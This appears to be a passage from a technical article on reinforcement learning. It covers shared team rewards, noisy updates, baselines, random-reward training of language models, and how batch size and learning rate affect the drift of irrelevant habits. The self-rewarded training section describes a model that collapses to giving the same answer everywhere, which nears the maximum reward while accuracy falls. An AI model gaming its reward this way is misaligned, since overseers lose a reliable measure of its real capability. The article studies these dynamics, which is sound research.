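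Many training systems also add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The bonus pulls the probability of an irrelevant action back towards 50 percent. For an agent that hops 90 percent of the time, a bonus with a weight of 0.005 acts like a penalty of about 0.011 per hop. Policies still become less random as they train. The skaters in Roller Champions had lower entropy after 60 million training steps than after 30 to 40 million, and Iskander and colleagues sometimes preferred the earlier models because their behaviour was less predictable. The drop in entropy could equally reflect useful skills.

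Random rewards can also weaken a habit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how they change the entropy of a policy with two actions. On average, entropy falls while the likelier action's probability is below 82.4 percent and rises once it is above. The same threshold applies to the hopping game. Random rewards therefore tend to push the agent away from an even split, but once the split is very lopsided, they tend slightly to even it out. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), some policies started out choosing one action almost every time and had to change to earn more. No method escaped this starting point when rewards were noiseless, but with noise the paper's alternative estimator could.

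*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a theory of the same drift in language models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that is popular for training models to reason. When several solutions to a problem are equally correct, they earn the same reward, but sampling noise still shifts the model among them until it settles on one or a few. The equation for this drift resembles the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which a gene variant with no benefit can take over a population by chance.

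*Rate or Fate?* (2026) follows the average course of training and finds that noise in the reward changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as the reward still separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. If the reward does this half as well as a perfect one, training needs about twice as many steps. This finding fits the case where hopping lowers the reward, since the average update then discourages it. It gives no such reassurance when hopping has no effect on the reward, because the average update is then zero and only noise changes how often the agent hops.

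### Baselines and early commitment

A wrong baseline can still affect individual runs. If the baseline is too low, most returns exceed it, and most sampled actions become more likely whether or not they helped.

In a team, the baseline could easily become outdated when the teammates improve. Suppose the four other agents now bring in one point on average, while agent *i*'s baseline is still zero. If the agent happens to hop ten times and stand six times in a batch, the outdated baseline alone raises the hop logit by 0.125 before the learning rate is applied, which is half a standard deviation of the original noise. The agent reinforces hopping because it hopped more often. This extra push disappears once the baseline catches up, but the logit does not move back. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) describes baselines as problematic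 in multi-agent training for a related reason, which is that the other agents' policies keep changing.

The clearest study of the effect uses a single agent. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) examines bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options, called arms, and receives a reward. In the simplest problem, one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. The baseline was set to −1, so both rewards exceeded it and pulling either arm made the agent more likely to choose that arm again. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5, 14 or 22 percent got stuck on the arm that gave 0, depending on the learning rate, with the highest rate producing the 22 percent.

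A second experiment separated the effect of the baseline from that of variance in the updates. The three arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent at first chose the best one less than 1 percent of the time. The experiment compared two baselines that give updates with the same variance, one set 0.5 above the minimum-variance value and one set 0.5 below it. All fifteen plotted runs reached the best arm with the higher baseline, but some settled on the second-best with the lower one. Some runs also went wrong with the minimum-variance baseline, so minimising variance was not the safest choice.

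Chung and colleagues call the low-baseline behaviour "committal" and describe a vicious cycle in which a bad update leads to a worse policy, which collects worse data for the next update. They proved that keeping every action's chance of being sampled high enough prevents this cycle. When the baseline is too high, the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did, so it learns more slowly but doesn't get stuck as easily.

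These results come from the natural policy gradient, a variant that in these problems divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. Its steps therefore don't shrink near certainty as the steps described above do, and a run can get stuck permanently. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved convergence on the two-armed problem. The experiments are good evidence that baselines affect early commitment, but weaker evidence that PPO agents get stuck permanently. In all of them one arm was better, whereas neither hopping nor standing is better than the other.

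A follow-up paper, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), found that the usual baseline, an estimate of the expected return, makes the updates less aggressive, which lets the natural policy gradient reach the best policy. The variance of the updates remains unbounded with or without the baseline. In a more recent parallel, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that giving successes too much weight relative to failures made a language model's entropy collapse. A low baseline also shifts the weight towards successes.

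### Language models trained on random rewards

Making the reward random is the most direct way to see what training does without a useful signal, and several groups have done this with language models. All of these experiments were single-agent: one model answered maths questions alone, and its reward varied because of a random number generator instead of teammates' actions.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every word of the answer gets that same advantage. In the random condition, each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content.

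When answers were rewarded at random with a 50 percent chance, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards with chances of 70, 30 and 0.1 percent also led to large gains. A chance of zero changed nothing, as expected, because identical rewards give no answer an advantage. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, improved little on random rewards or got worse.

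Much of the gain comes from the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9 percent of those answers and in 28.0 percent of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as high as 95.6 percent. Shao and colleagues also showed that the code was helping. When they made the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4 percent.

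Writing code became more common during training even though it made no difference to the reward. This is close to superstition as defined earlier, but superstition also requires that the habit persist because it coincided with reward. If coincidence were the only cause, code should have become rarer about as often as it became more common, and this model's accuracy should have fallen as often as it rose. The consistent gains suggest a systematic cause.

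Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that removes the benefit of moving an action's probability beyond a set margin. The margin is proportional to the action's probability before the update. With a typical setting of 20 percent, a word at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent in one round of updates, while a word at 1 percent can only reach 1.2 percent. The advantages average zero, but after clipping the updates no longer do, and according to this explanation they favour whatever the model already did often. When they removed clipping in three ways, the rise in code disappeared and there was no robust gain in accuracy over 650 training steps. But those runs were very unstable, and with different random seeds some improved and others got worse, much as a random walk would.

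The original paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and add that random rewards can produce large gains that do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four methods of training language models on random rewards in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025). Two of the methods, which follow the true policy gradient or a close approximation, left accuracy flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and damaged it with another. They then trained a policy without language to choose between two arms with the same average reward, which is nearly the same problem as hopping or standing still. The plain policy gradient did not favour either arm, but GRPO drifted towards whichever arm the policy had favoured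 at the start.

Chen and colleagues, who calculated the entropy threshold above, disagree about clipping. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. Accuracy often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes fell with it on. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less persuasive than the runs, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards. A much smaller push in a constant direction could still outweigh it over many updates, as the small penalty for hopping does.

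They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already right most of the time. Without clipping, the accuracy of a distilled Llama model (trained on a stronger model's answers) rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before its training broke down at around step 150. On harder problems, the Qwen model's accuracy fluctuated but improved little. *Mirage or Method?* likewise links such odd results to how good the model already is at the task.

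A third explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, the model could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. To avoid problems the model might have memorised, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and inconsistent. Chen and colleagues reply that their distilled Llama model also improved, while a smaller Qwen model that may also have been trained on the test problems did not. But they acknowledge signs that the models the distilled Llama was derived from had been trained on MATH-500 too, so the comparison doesn't rule out memorisation.

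According to the review, the question is open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. For instance, Oertell's group cut answers off at a quarter of the length the model can handle and used a learning rate one-fifth of Shao's.

The algebra of the shared reward in these experiments also applies to teams, because the update rule is the same whether the reward comes from a coin flip or a teammate's goal. A bias towards existing behaviour may carry over less well. Qwen already wrote code in most of its answers, but an agent that starts from random settings usually has no strong preference to amplify, so one would first have to arise by chance. A direct test would put several agents in one game, give one of them an action with no effect, and record how often that action becomes a habit under a team reward and under an individual reward.

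## Why the problem grows with the number of agents

In the hopping game, each of the four teammates adds 0.25 to the variance of agent *i*'s update. Teammates act independently, so 100 of them would add 25. The table shows the effect at a learning rate of 0.1, with batches of 16 episodes in every row except the second.

| | 4 other agents | 100 other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of an update | 0.25 | 1.25 |
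| Episodes per batch needed to bring it to 0.25 | 16 | 400 |
| Average updates until the agent hops 90 or 10 percent of the time, if hopping is free | 9,600 | 380 |
| Chance of reaching 90 percent before 10, if each hop costs 0.05 | 1 in 6,600 | 41 percent |

The noise grows with the square root of the number of other agents, so 25 times as many produce five times the noise. The batch needed to cancel the extra noise grows in direct proportion to the number of other agents, from 16 episodes to 400. The last row matters most for superstition. A penalty that almost always prevented the habit in the small team has little effect in the large one, because the contributions of 100 other agents mask it.

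These figures assume that every new teammate is as noisy as the first four, and that nobody adjusts the batch or the learning rate.

### A bound on the noise from other agents

Kuba and colleagues proved a general limit on this noise. For a team of *n* agents, it is:

$$\text{Var}\left[g^i_{\text{joint}}\right] - \text{Var}\left[g^i_{\text{own}}\right] \;\le\; \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j \neq i}\epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

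The left side compares the variance of two versions of agent *i*'s update. Both multiply the log-probability gradient of its action by an expected return. The first version uses the expected return given the actions of all the agents. The second uses the expected return given agent *i*'s action alone, averaged over the others' possible actions. The two versions have the same average, so the difference in variance is the noise added by what the others happened to do. The theorem assumes that both versions use the exact expected returns, not estimates.

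On the right, *B*ᵢ is the greatest length that agent *i*'s log-probability gradient can have. Agent *j*'s influence, εⱼ, is the most that any single action of agent *j* can change the expected return from its average under agent *j*'s policy, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The plain ε is the largest of these values. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The bound doubles when the number of other agents doubles and quadruples when their influence doubles.

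The proof starts with a single state. Since both updates have the same average, the difference in their variances comes entirely from the gap between the two expected returns. This gap is the joint advantage of the other agents, or how much better their particular actions are than their usual ones, given what agent *i* did. For any *m* agents in any order, the joint advantage splits into a sum:

$$A^{1,\dots,m}(s, a^1, \dots, a^m) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} A^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^{j-1};\, a^j)$$

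Each term is the change in the expected return when one more agent's action becomes known. When the terms are added, the intermediate values cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In the hopping game, each term is that teammate's +1 or −1.

Given the earlier actions, each term averages zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, which produces the linear growth. The proof then replaces each term with agent *j*'s advantage when everyone else's actions are known. That advantage has at least as much variance as the term it replaces, and its size is at most εⱼ. Multiplying by the square of *B*ᵢ gives the bound for one step. Summing over all steps introduces the factor 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 for a typical γ of 0.99. This sum treats the noise at different steps as uncorrelated, which may not hold within a real episode.

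The theorem gives only an upper bound. The hopping game has one step, *B*ᵢ is 0.5 and each teammate's influence is 1, so the bound is 0.25 per teammate, which is exactly the variance each one adds. But if the four teammates learn to contribute +1 in 99.9 percent of episodes, the variance they add falls to 0.004, while the bound rises to about 4 because it is calculated from each teammate's worst action, however rare. A large team is therefore likely to be noisiest while its members are still exploring. Kuba and colleagues also derived baselines that remove part of the noise.

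In Roller Champions, five other skaters, including opponents, affect each agent's reward. If each of them added as much noise as a teammate does in the hopping game, a batch of 20 episodes would be as precise as a batch of 16 in the hopping game with four teammates. The number of players alone would not have required a much larger batch.

### A measurement with up to 1,500 agents

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the variance in a one-step congestion game. Each agent places one unit of demand on one resource, and there are as many resources as agents. Each resource has a random capacity between 0.5 and 1.5. The shared reward is the negative sum of each resource's squared load divided by its capacity, so crowding onto a low-capacity resource lowers the reward most.

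The exact gradient can be calculated for this game, which is rarely possible for realistic tasks. The agents chose at random with fixed probabilities and did not learn. The load on a resource is a sum of independent yes-or-no choices, so its average and the average of its square follow from the agents' probabilities. These two averages give a formula for the expected reward, and differentiating it gives the exact gradient for each agent.

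Yang and Liu then drew 4,000 joint choices and estimated every agent's gradient separately from each one. They used the exact expected reward as the baseline, so a poor baseline could not have added to the noise. They measured the variance as the average squared distance between these estimates and the exact gradient. They repeated this for five random sets of capacities and probabilities at each team size.

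The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. Averaging about 640 samples in the largest game would give the same precision as a single sample in the smallest. Yang and Liu describe the growth as almost linear and infer that the batch must grow with the number of agents to keep the error constant. The variance of the signal from their own training method levelled off at about 2.

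The number of agents rose 300-fold and the variance 640-fold, so the variance grew somewhat faster than linearly. One likely reason is that agents in the larger games also had more resources to choose from, which makes the log-probability gradient larger. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of adding agents. It also measured only noise, while the difficulty of learning also depends on the size of the exact gradient.

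### When the variance falls but learning gets harder

In the hopping and congestion games, the range of possible returns grows with team size, but in many games it doesn't. A one-point goal in Roller Champions would still give a reward of 2 if each team had thirty skaters, so the variance of the return could not keep growing in proportion to team size. Extra agents can still make learning harder, because each has less influence on the result.

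Lowe and colleagues, in the 2017 paper that called baselines problematic for teams, give an extreme example. Each of *N* agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. The team earns 1 if everyone chooses 1, and nothing otherwise. (The paper's statement of the result rewards any unanimous choice, but its proof uses this version. If unanimous zeros also paid, the true gradient at the starting point would be zero and no direction would be right.)

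With no baseline, an episode without reward produces no update. The agents learn only when all of them choose 1, which has probability 0.5 to the power *N*. The chance that an episode moves the policies in the right direction therefore halves with each added agent. In the table, a nonzero update counts as size 1.

| Agents | Chance that an episode produces an update | Variance of the update | Average update divided by its standard deviation |
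|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.030 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | 0.00098 |

The variance falls because nearly every update is zero, but the average update falls faster than the standard deviation, so the signal becomes harder to detect. For the average update to be as large as its noise, a batch needs about 1,000 episodes with 10 agents and about a million with 20.

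The chance of a step in the right direction isn't a reliable measure either. In this example, unrewarded episodes produce no update rather than a wrong one. If each agent subtracted the expected return as a baseline, these episodes would produce small updates, about half of them in the right direction. With five agents, the chance of a correct step would rise from 3 to 53 percent, but the signal-to-noise ratio would hardly change.

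Variance means little unless it is compared with the signal. Raising the team's reward for success from 1 to 10, for example, would multiply the variance by 100 without making the game any harder.

This comparison also matters for superstition, even though only noise moves the probability of an irrelevant action. The learning rate has to be high enough for the agents to learn the useful actions in the time available. If the signal for those actions is weak, the designer must raise the rate, which makes the probabilities of irrelevant actions drift further too, even if the variance is low. Adam has a similar effect automatically, because it scales up small gradients.

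### What teammates add

A shared reward also has benefits, which *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* examines alongside the drawbacks. In its experiments, each agent receives the average of its team's individual rewards, whereas agents in Roller Champions receive the full amount. Averaging shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as with the full amount. As a team grows, one agent's share of the average falls in inverse proportion to the team's size, but the random variation in the average falls only with the square root of that size.

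The paper's first theorem concerns actions that earn nothing themselves but allow a reward elsewhere. In its example, visiting one location, the switch, turns on a reward at a second location, and someone must visit the switch again after each collection. An agent alone gets nothing when it visits the switch, but in a team it receives a share of whatever its teammates collect at that moment. If each of the *n* − 1 teammates is away from the reward location with probability ζ, at least one of them is there with probability 1 − ζⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 1 as the team grows. According to the paper, this shared reward attracts agents to the switch.

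This benefit relies on the same kind of coincidence as superstition. A teammate's reward arrives whether the agent is at the switch or standing somewhere useless. Visiting the switch is better only because it makes later rewards possible, and the agent needs enough data to detect this advantage.

The second theorem is that an agent's information about the value of its actions goes to zero as the team grows without limit. The argument is that an average over many members hardly varies, so it contains little information about what any one of them did. The proof is loose because it treats the entropy of an ever narrower bell curve as approaching zero, when under the formula used the entropy would fall towards negative infinity. The intuition still holds, because one agent's behaviour barely affects the average in a team of a thousand.

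The paper tested team size in four environments:

- **4-States** adds two useless locations to the switch game. An agent alone earned 25.2 percent of the best possible reward, and a team of two earned 66.5 percent. About a third of all moves were random by design, so the pair did well. Agents in larger teams came to expect similar returns from every action, and they visited the switch more often than they should have.
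- In an **iterated prisoner's dilemma**, agents without teammates learned to defect. One teammate was enough for cooperation to spread, although an agent met that teammate only 3 percent of the time. With teams of 30, agents behaved almost randomly.
- In **Cleanup**, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Teams of two and four earned the most, with half the agents cleaning and half picking apples.
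- In **Neural MMO**, agents gather food and water on a large map. An agent alone earned nothing, teams of two to four did best, and larger teams did worse.

A run of Cleanup with six agents came closest to showing a superstition. Three agents cleaned the river, two of them on the same stretch. The researchers judged that the team would have done better if one of these two had picked apples instead. The duplicate cleaner received a share of the reward for every apple, so rewards that its teammate made possible could have kept it cleaning. But the researchers did not replace its actions to test whether the apples would have grown anyway.

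Most agents in large Cleanup teams did not develop firm habits. Their policies tended to stay more random than those in small teams, whereas a superstitious agent should strongly favour some useless action. An average could hide a few superstitious agents, but the results suggest that poor credit assignment more often leaves agents with no strong preference for any action.

The decline in large teams may have causes other than credit assignment. In Cleanup, the team was the entire population, so a bigger team also meant more agents competing for apples on the same map. In Neural MMO, agents in large teams got in each other's way. The 4-States results are more convincing, because agents there do not obstruct each other and the paper compared each team with the best score possible for its size. A control group with the same number of agents but individual rewards would have better separated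 the effects of crowding from those of credit assignment.

### Team and individual rewards in Space Invaders

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, made that kind of comparison with two agents in the arcade game Space Invaders, where both players shoot at the same aliens. They removed the points that a player normally gets when the other is hit, so that the agents had no reason to compete. Each agent received either its own reward or the sum of both agents' rewards, depending on the condition. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

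The choice of reward made little difference. Multi-agent PPO, whose value estimates use information from both players, scored about the same with either reward, and so did a version with memory. Independent learners, which treat the other player as part of the game, also did no worse with the team reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that these learners could link both agents' actions to the high rewards that followed.

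The effect should be small here. With only one other agent, the sum in Kuba's bound has a single term. If the two players' rewards vary equally and independently, their sum has a standard deviation only 41 percent higher than that of one player's reward. The two agents also shared one network. When one agent shot an alien, the update reinforced both agents' actions, but half of that experience came from the agent that fired, and that half improved the policy both agents used. Sharing a network makes it harder, too, for one agent to develop a ritual that the other lacks.

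Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to games with few agents, identical tasks and a full view of the game. Their paper is not entirely consistent on this point. They argue that the independent learners scored lower than multi-agent PPO because the team reward is noisy, and an agent can receive a large reward after doing nothing. But the independent learners did no better with individual rewards, so the noise probably doesn't explain their lower scores.

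The comparison also measured only scores, which the pointless web searches in the tool-use experiment barely affected. An agent in Space Invaders could also learn a useless movement from its partner's rewards, and if the movement lost few points, it would not show up in the scores.

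## What a larger batch changes, and what it does not

The noise that teammates add to an agent's updates averages to zero, so one remedy is to collect more episodes before each update, as Iskander and colleagues did for Roller Champions. How well this works depends on the learning rate used with the larger batch.

### Averaging over more episodes

Let *g*₁ to *g*_B be the updates that *B* separate episodes would produce, each with variance σ². If the episodes are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, and dividing the sum by *B* divides its variance by *B*²:

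$$\text{Var}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\right] = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{Var}[g_i] = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

The standard deviation falls only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times larger is 10 times more precise.

In the five-agent hopping game with a penalty of 0.05 per hop, σ² is 1 and the true gradient starts at −0.0125. The table extends the earlier normal approximation to larger batches.

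| Episodes in the batch | Standard deviation of the update | Chance that the update favours hopping |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 48 percent |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 31 percent |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 16 percent |
| 160,000 | 0.0025 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Even with a batch of 1,600 episodes, the update moves the logit in the wrong direction almost a third of the time. If hopping has no effect on the reward, neither direction is wrong, and an update is as likely to favour hopping with 160,000 episodes as with 16. The larger batch still helps, because its typical update moves the logit only a hundredth as far.

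### The gradient noise scale

How large a batch is worth collecting depends on the size of the noise relative to the signal. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measure this with the gradient noise scale, which in its simplified form is:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

*G* is the true gradient, which a batch of unlimited size would give. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient from a single sample, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of that gradient's components. The noise scale is measured in the same unit as the batch size, such as episodes or time steps.

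For the costly hop, the noise scale is 1 divided by 0.0125², or 6,400 episodes. With 100 other agents instead of four, the variance is 25 and the noise scale rises to 160,000 episodes. McCandlish and colleagues expected large noise scales in complex reinforcement learning tasks, partly because of the credit assignment problem.

At a batch size equal to the noise scale, signal and noise are equally strong. If the learning rate is the best one for each batch size, an update then achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. A batch a tenth as large achieves one eleventh of it, and a batch ten times as large achieves ten elevenths. Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade between the number of updates, *S*, and the amount of data, *E*, needed to reach a chosen level of performance:

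$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

*S*min is the minimum number of updates, and *E*min is the minimum amount of data. Training at the critical batch size, *B*crit, takes twice the minimum of both. At a tenth of that size, it takes eleven times the minimum number of updates but only 10 percent more data than the minimum. At ten times the critical size, it takes only 10 percent more updates than the minimum but eleven times the minimum data.

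The theory predicts that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale, which takes much less compute to measure. The average squared length of a batch's gradient is |*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives both |*G*|² and tr(Σ).

The prediction is rough because it assumes plain gradient steps and a loss that curves equally in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues found it correct to within about a factor of ten on their tasks. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly during language-model training and found that the noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Across the 433 runs that Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected in *OpenGNS*, the noise scale tended to be too high for image classification and too low for generating text or images. For value-based reinforcement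 learning, which estimates the value of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports little correlation between the noise scale and the best batch size.

The noise scale is a single figure for all the parameters, including those for irrelevant actions such as a free hop. The true gradient for the hop is zero, so the noise scale for that parameter alone is infinite. A batch large enough for the agents to learn to score efficiently can still leave the hop logit changing only because of noise. Beyond the critical batch size, extra episodes do little for useful learning but continue to reduce this noise.

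### The learning rate does the same work

Habits form over many updates, so the noise that matters is what has built up by the time the agents have learned to play. The following argument about superstition is a deduction from the update rule, not a published finding.

Suppose a useful action has a true gradient *g*, and the agents have learned it once its logit has moved a distance *D*. At learning rate α, this takes *D*/(α*g*) updates. Over the same updates, the logit of an irrelevant action takes random steps, each with variance α²σ²/*B*. If the steps are small and *g* and σ² stay roughly constant, the accumulated variance is:

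$$V = \frac{D}{\alpha g}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{B} = \frac{D\sigma^2}{g}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{B}$$

The noise depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter therefore reduces the noise as much as quadrupling the batch does, and raising both by the same factor leaves the noise unchanged.

The same ratio also affects whether a habit with a small penalty takes hold. The earlier formula for the chance of reaching 90 percent hopping before 10 percent was 1/(1 + 9ᵏ). With a batch of *B* episodes and a penalty of *c* per hop, *k* becomes *cB*/(2α). The table uses a penalty of 0.005 per hop and compares the updates and episodes needed for the same useful progress.

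| Episodes per batch | Learning rate | Chance of reaching 90 percent first | Updates needed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 29 percent | 1× | 1× |
| 64 | 0.1 | 2.9 percent | 1× | 4× |
| 16 | 0.025 | 2.9 percent | 4× | 4× |
| 64 | 0.4 | 29 percent | 0.25× | 1× |

Both safer settings need four times as much data. The larger batch is the faster of the two because many copies of a game can run in parallel, but updates must happen one after another.

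For a fixed number of episodes, the batch size does not affect the accumulated signal-to-noise ratio. After *S* updates, the signal is α*gS* and the standard deviation of the noise is ασ√(*S*/*B*). Their ratio is *g*√(*SB*)/σ, where *SB* is the total number of episodes. So 100 updates of 16 episodes and a single update of 1,600 both leave a 31 percent chance that the agent hops more than it did at the start.

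At a learning rate of 0.1, noise typically shifts the probability of hopping by 6 percentage points over the 100 small-batch updates, but by only 0.06 points in the single large-batch update. The larger batch gives no better evidence from the same episodes, but it keeps the agent close to its starting point until more evidence arrives. This helps because a habit is slow to correct once the agent is almost certain to act on it.

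*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) explains the equivalence by comparing two updates with one update that has twice the batch size and twice the learning rate. The only difference is that the second small update uses a gradient computed after the first has moved the parameters. When updates are mostly noise, a single update moves the parameters too little for this difference to matter.

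This holds only well below the critical batch size. As the batch nears and passes that size, the best learning rate levels off, so a larger batch reduces the accumulated noise even if the designer retunes the rate. By the formulas of McCandlish and colleagues, raising the batch from the noise scale to ten times the noise scale cuts the variance 5.5-fold and requires 5.5 times as much data, so the variance still falls in proportion to the extra data, as before.

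McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio of learning rate to batch size the "temperature" of training. In an appendix they model the loss as a bowl, with the parameters jittering around the bottom more widely at higher temperatures. They then tested an image classifier and a language model, briefly cutting the temperature 16-fold by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batch, or doing both. Each time, the measured noise scale rose about 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value once they restored the settings.

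Their model differs from the hopping game in that the sides of the bowl pull the parameters back, so the jitter settles at a fixed width. In the game, nothing pulls back the logit of a free hop, so its variance keeps growing as long as the noise lasts. An entropy bonus would pull it back, and the logit's spread would then depend on the bonus and the same ratio of learning rate to batch size.

Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's size, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size when noise dominates. An irrelevant logit therefore takes random steps of about the same length at any batch size. A larger batch helps only because the useful logits move faster, so the agents need fewer updates. If a designer quadruples the batch but runs the same number of updates, the irrelevant logit drifts about as far.

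With Adam, the noise for a given amount of progress depends on α/√*B*, so raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size cancels the benefit of a larger batch. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) derives that under this rule neither the useful movement per sample nor the noise per sample depends on the batch size. The language model in the temperature test also used Adam but followed α/*B*, possibly because the test was too short for Adam's running averages to adjust fully.

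Clipping makes PPO a partial exception to the equivalence. With larger batches the agent collects data less often, so clipping lets the policy move less for the same amount of data, and a higher learning rate can't fully compensate. Hilton and colleagues removed most of this effect by measuring the clipping limit from a moving average of recent policies. In ordinary PPO, a larger batch may restrain irrelevant habits somewhat more than expected from the ratio, but it also restrains useful learning.

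### A test from self-rewarded training

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, trained language models without an answer key and compared larger batches with and without a matching increase in learning rate. The model answers each problem several times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. This training often helps at first, but eventually the model may give the same answer to every problem, which brings the reward close to its maximum while accuracy falls.

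Ding tested batch size in a simplified simulation without a neural network. Each problem has two possible answers, and the logit for problem *i* is:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here *u*ᵢ belongs to that problem alone, *v* is a parameter shared by all the problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a real model, *v* could be any tendency that affects all answers alike, such as a preference for a certain number. Half of the problems initially lean towards one answer and half towards the other, so on average *v* is not pushed either way. But a chance imbalance in a batch can shift *v* slightly, and the majority-vote reward amplifies that shift while the problems are undecided.

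Meanwhile, the agents become more confident in their answer to each problem, which eventually stops the amplification. This takes longer with more problems, because each gets a smaller share of the training. Collapse therefore becomes likely above a threshold number of problems, and training is more stable when that threshold is higher.

According to Ding's derivation, the variance of the initial nudge is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The simulations agreed with this:

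- At a **fixed learning rate**, increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems raised the threshold from 355 to 765 problems, or 2.2-fold.
- With the **learning rate raised in proportion**, the threshold stayed between 521 and 572 over the same range.

The fixed-rate runs behind the first result all had the same number of updates for a given number of problems, so the largest batch in that range used 16 times as much data as the smallest.

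The pattern did not hold at a batch size of 512. With a proportional learning rate, every run collapsed because the steps had become too large for the small-step argument to apply. Every run also collapsed with a fixed rate, but the threshold may have been below 1,024 problems, the smallest number tested at that batch size.

A 16-fold larger batch gives only a 2.2-fold gain because the nudge grows exponentially once it exists. Halving its initial size therefore delays collapse only slightly, and the threshold depends on the logarithm of the batch size. A larger batch should help much more with an irrelevant action in a team, because its noise accumulates without this amplification and the batch size appears in an exponent in the formula for the hop that reduces reward.

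Ding's model also differs from a team in where the reward comes from and how the learning problems interact. The reward comes from agreement with the model's own answers rather than from the environment, and the problems affect each other through a shared parameter, whereas teammates do so through the environment. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the learning rate can cancel the effect of batch size, but only indirect evidence about superstition.

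A larger batch can also delay failures that noise didn't cause. Li and colleagues trained language models without clipping until they collapsed. If noise had caused the collapse, the number of samples before it should have grown with the inverse square of the learning rate. The fitted exponent was only about 0.7, closer to the 1 expected from steady movement in one direction than to the 2 expected from noise. In their theory, a larger batch at a fixed learning rate postpones both kinds of collapse. So if an odd behaviour disappears after a designer raises the batch size, this alone doesn't show that noise caused it.

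### What averaging cannot fix

The variance falls in proportion to the batch size only if the samples are independent. If every pair of samples has a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)$$

When the samples in a batch are positively correlated, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between any two samples and σ² is the variance of each one. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited batch gives an average no more precise than that of 10 independent samples. Copies of a game that use the same random numbers can produce such correlations. PPO's repeated passes over a batch don't help either, because they add no new samples.

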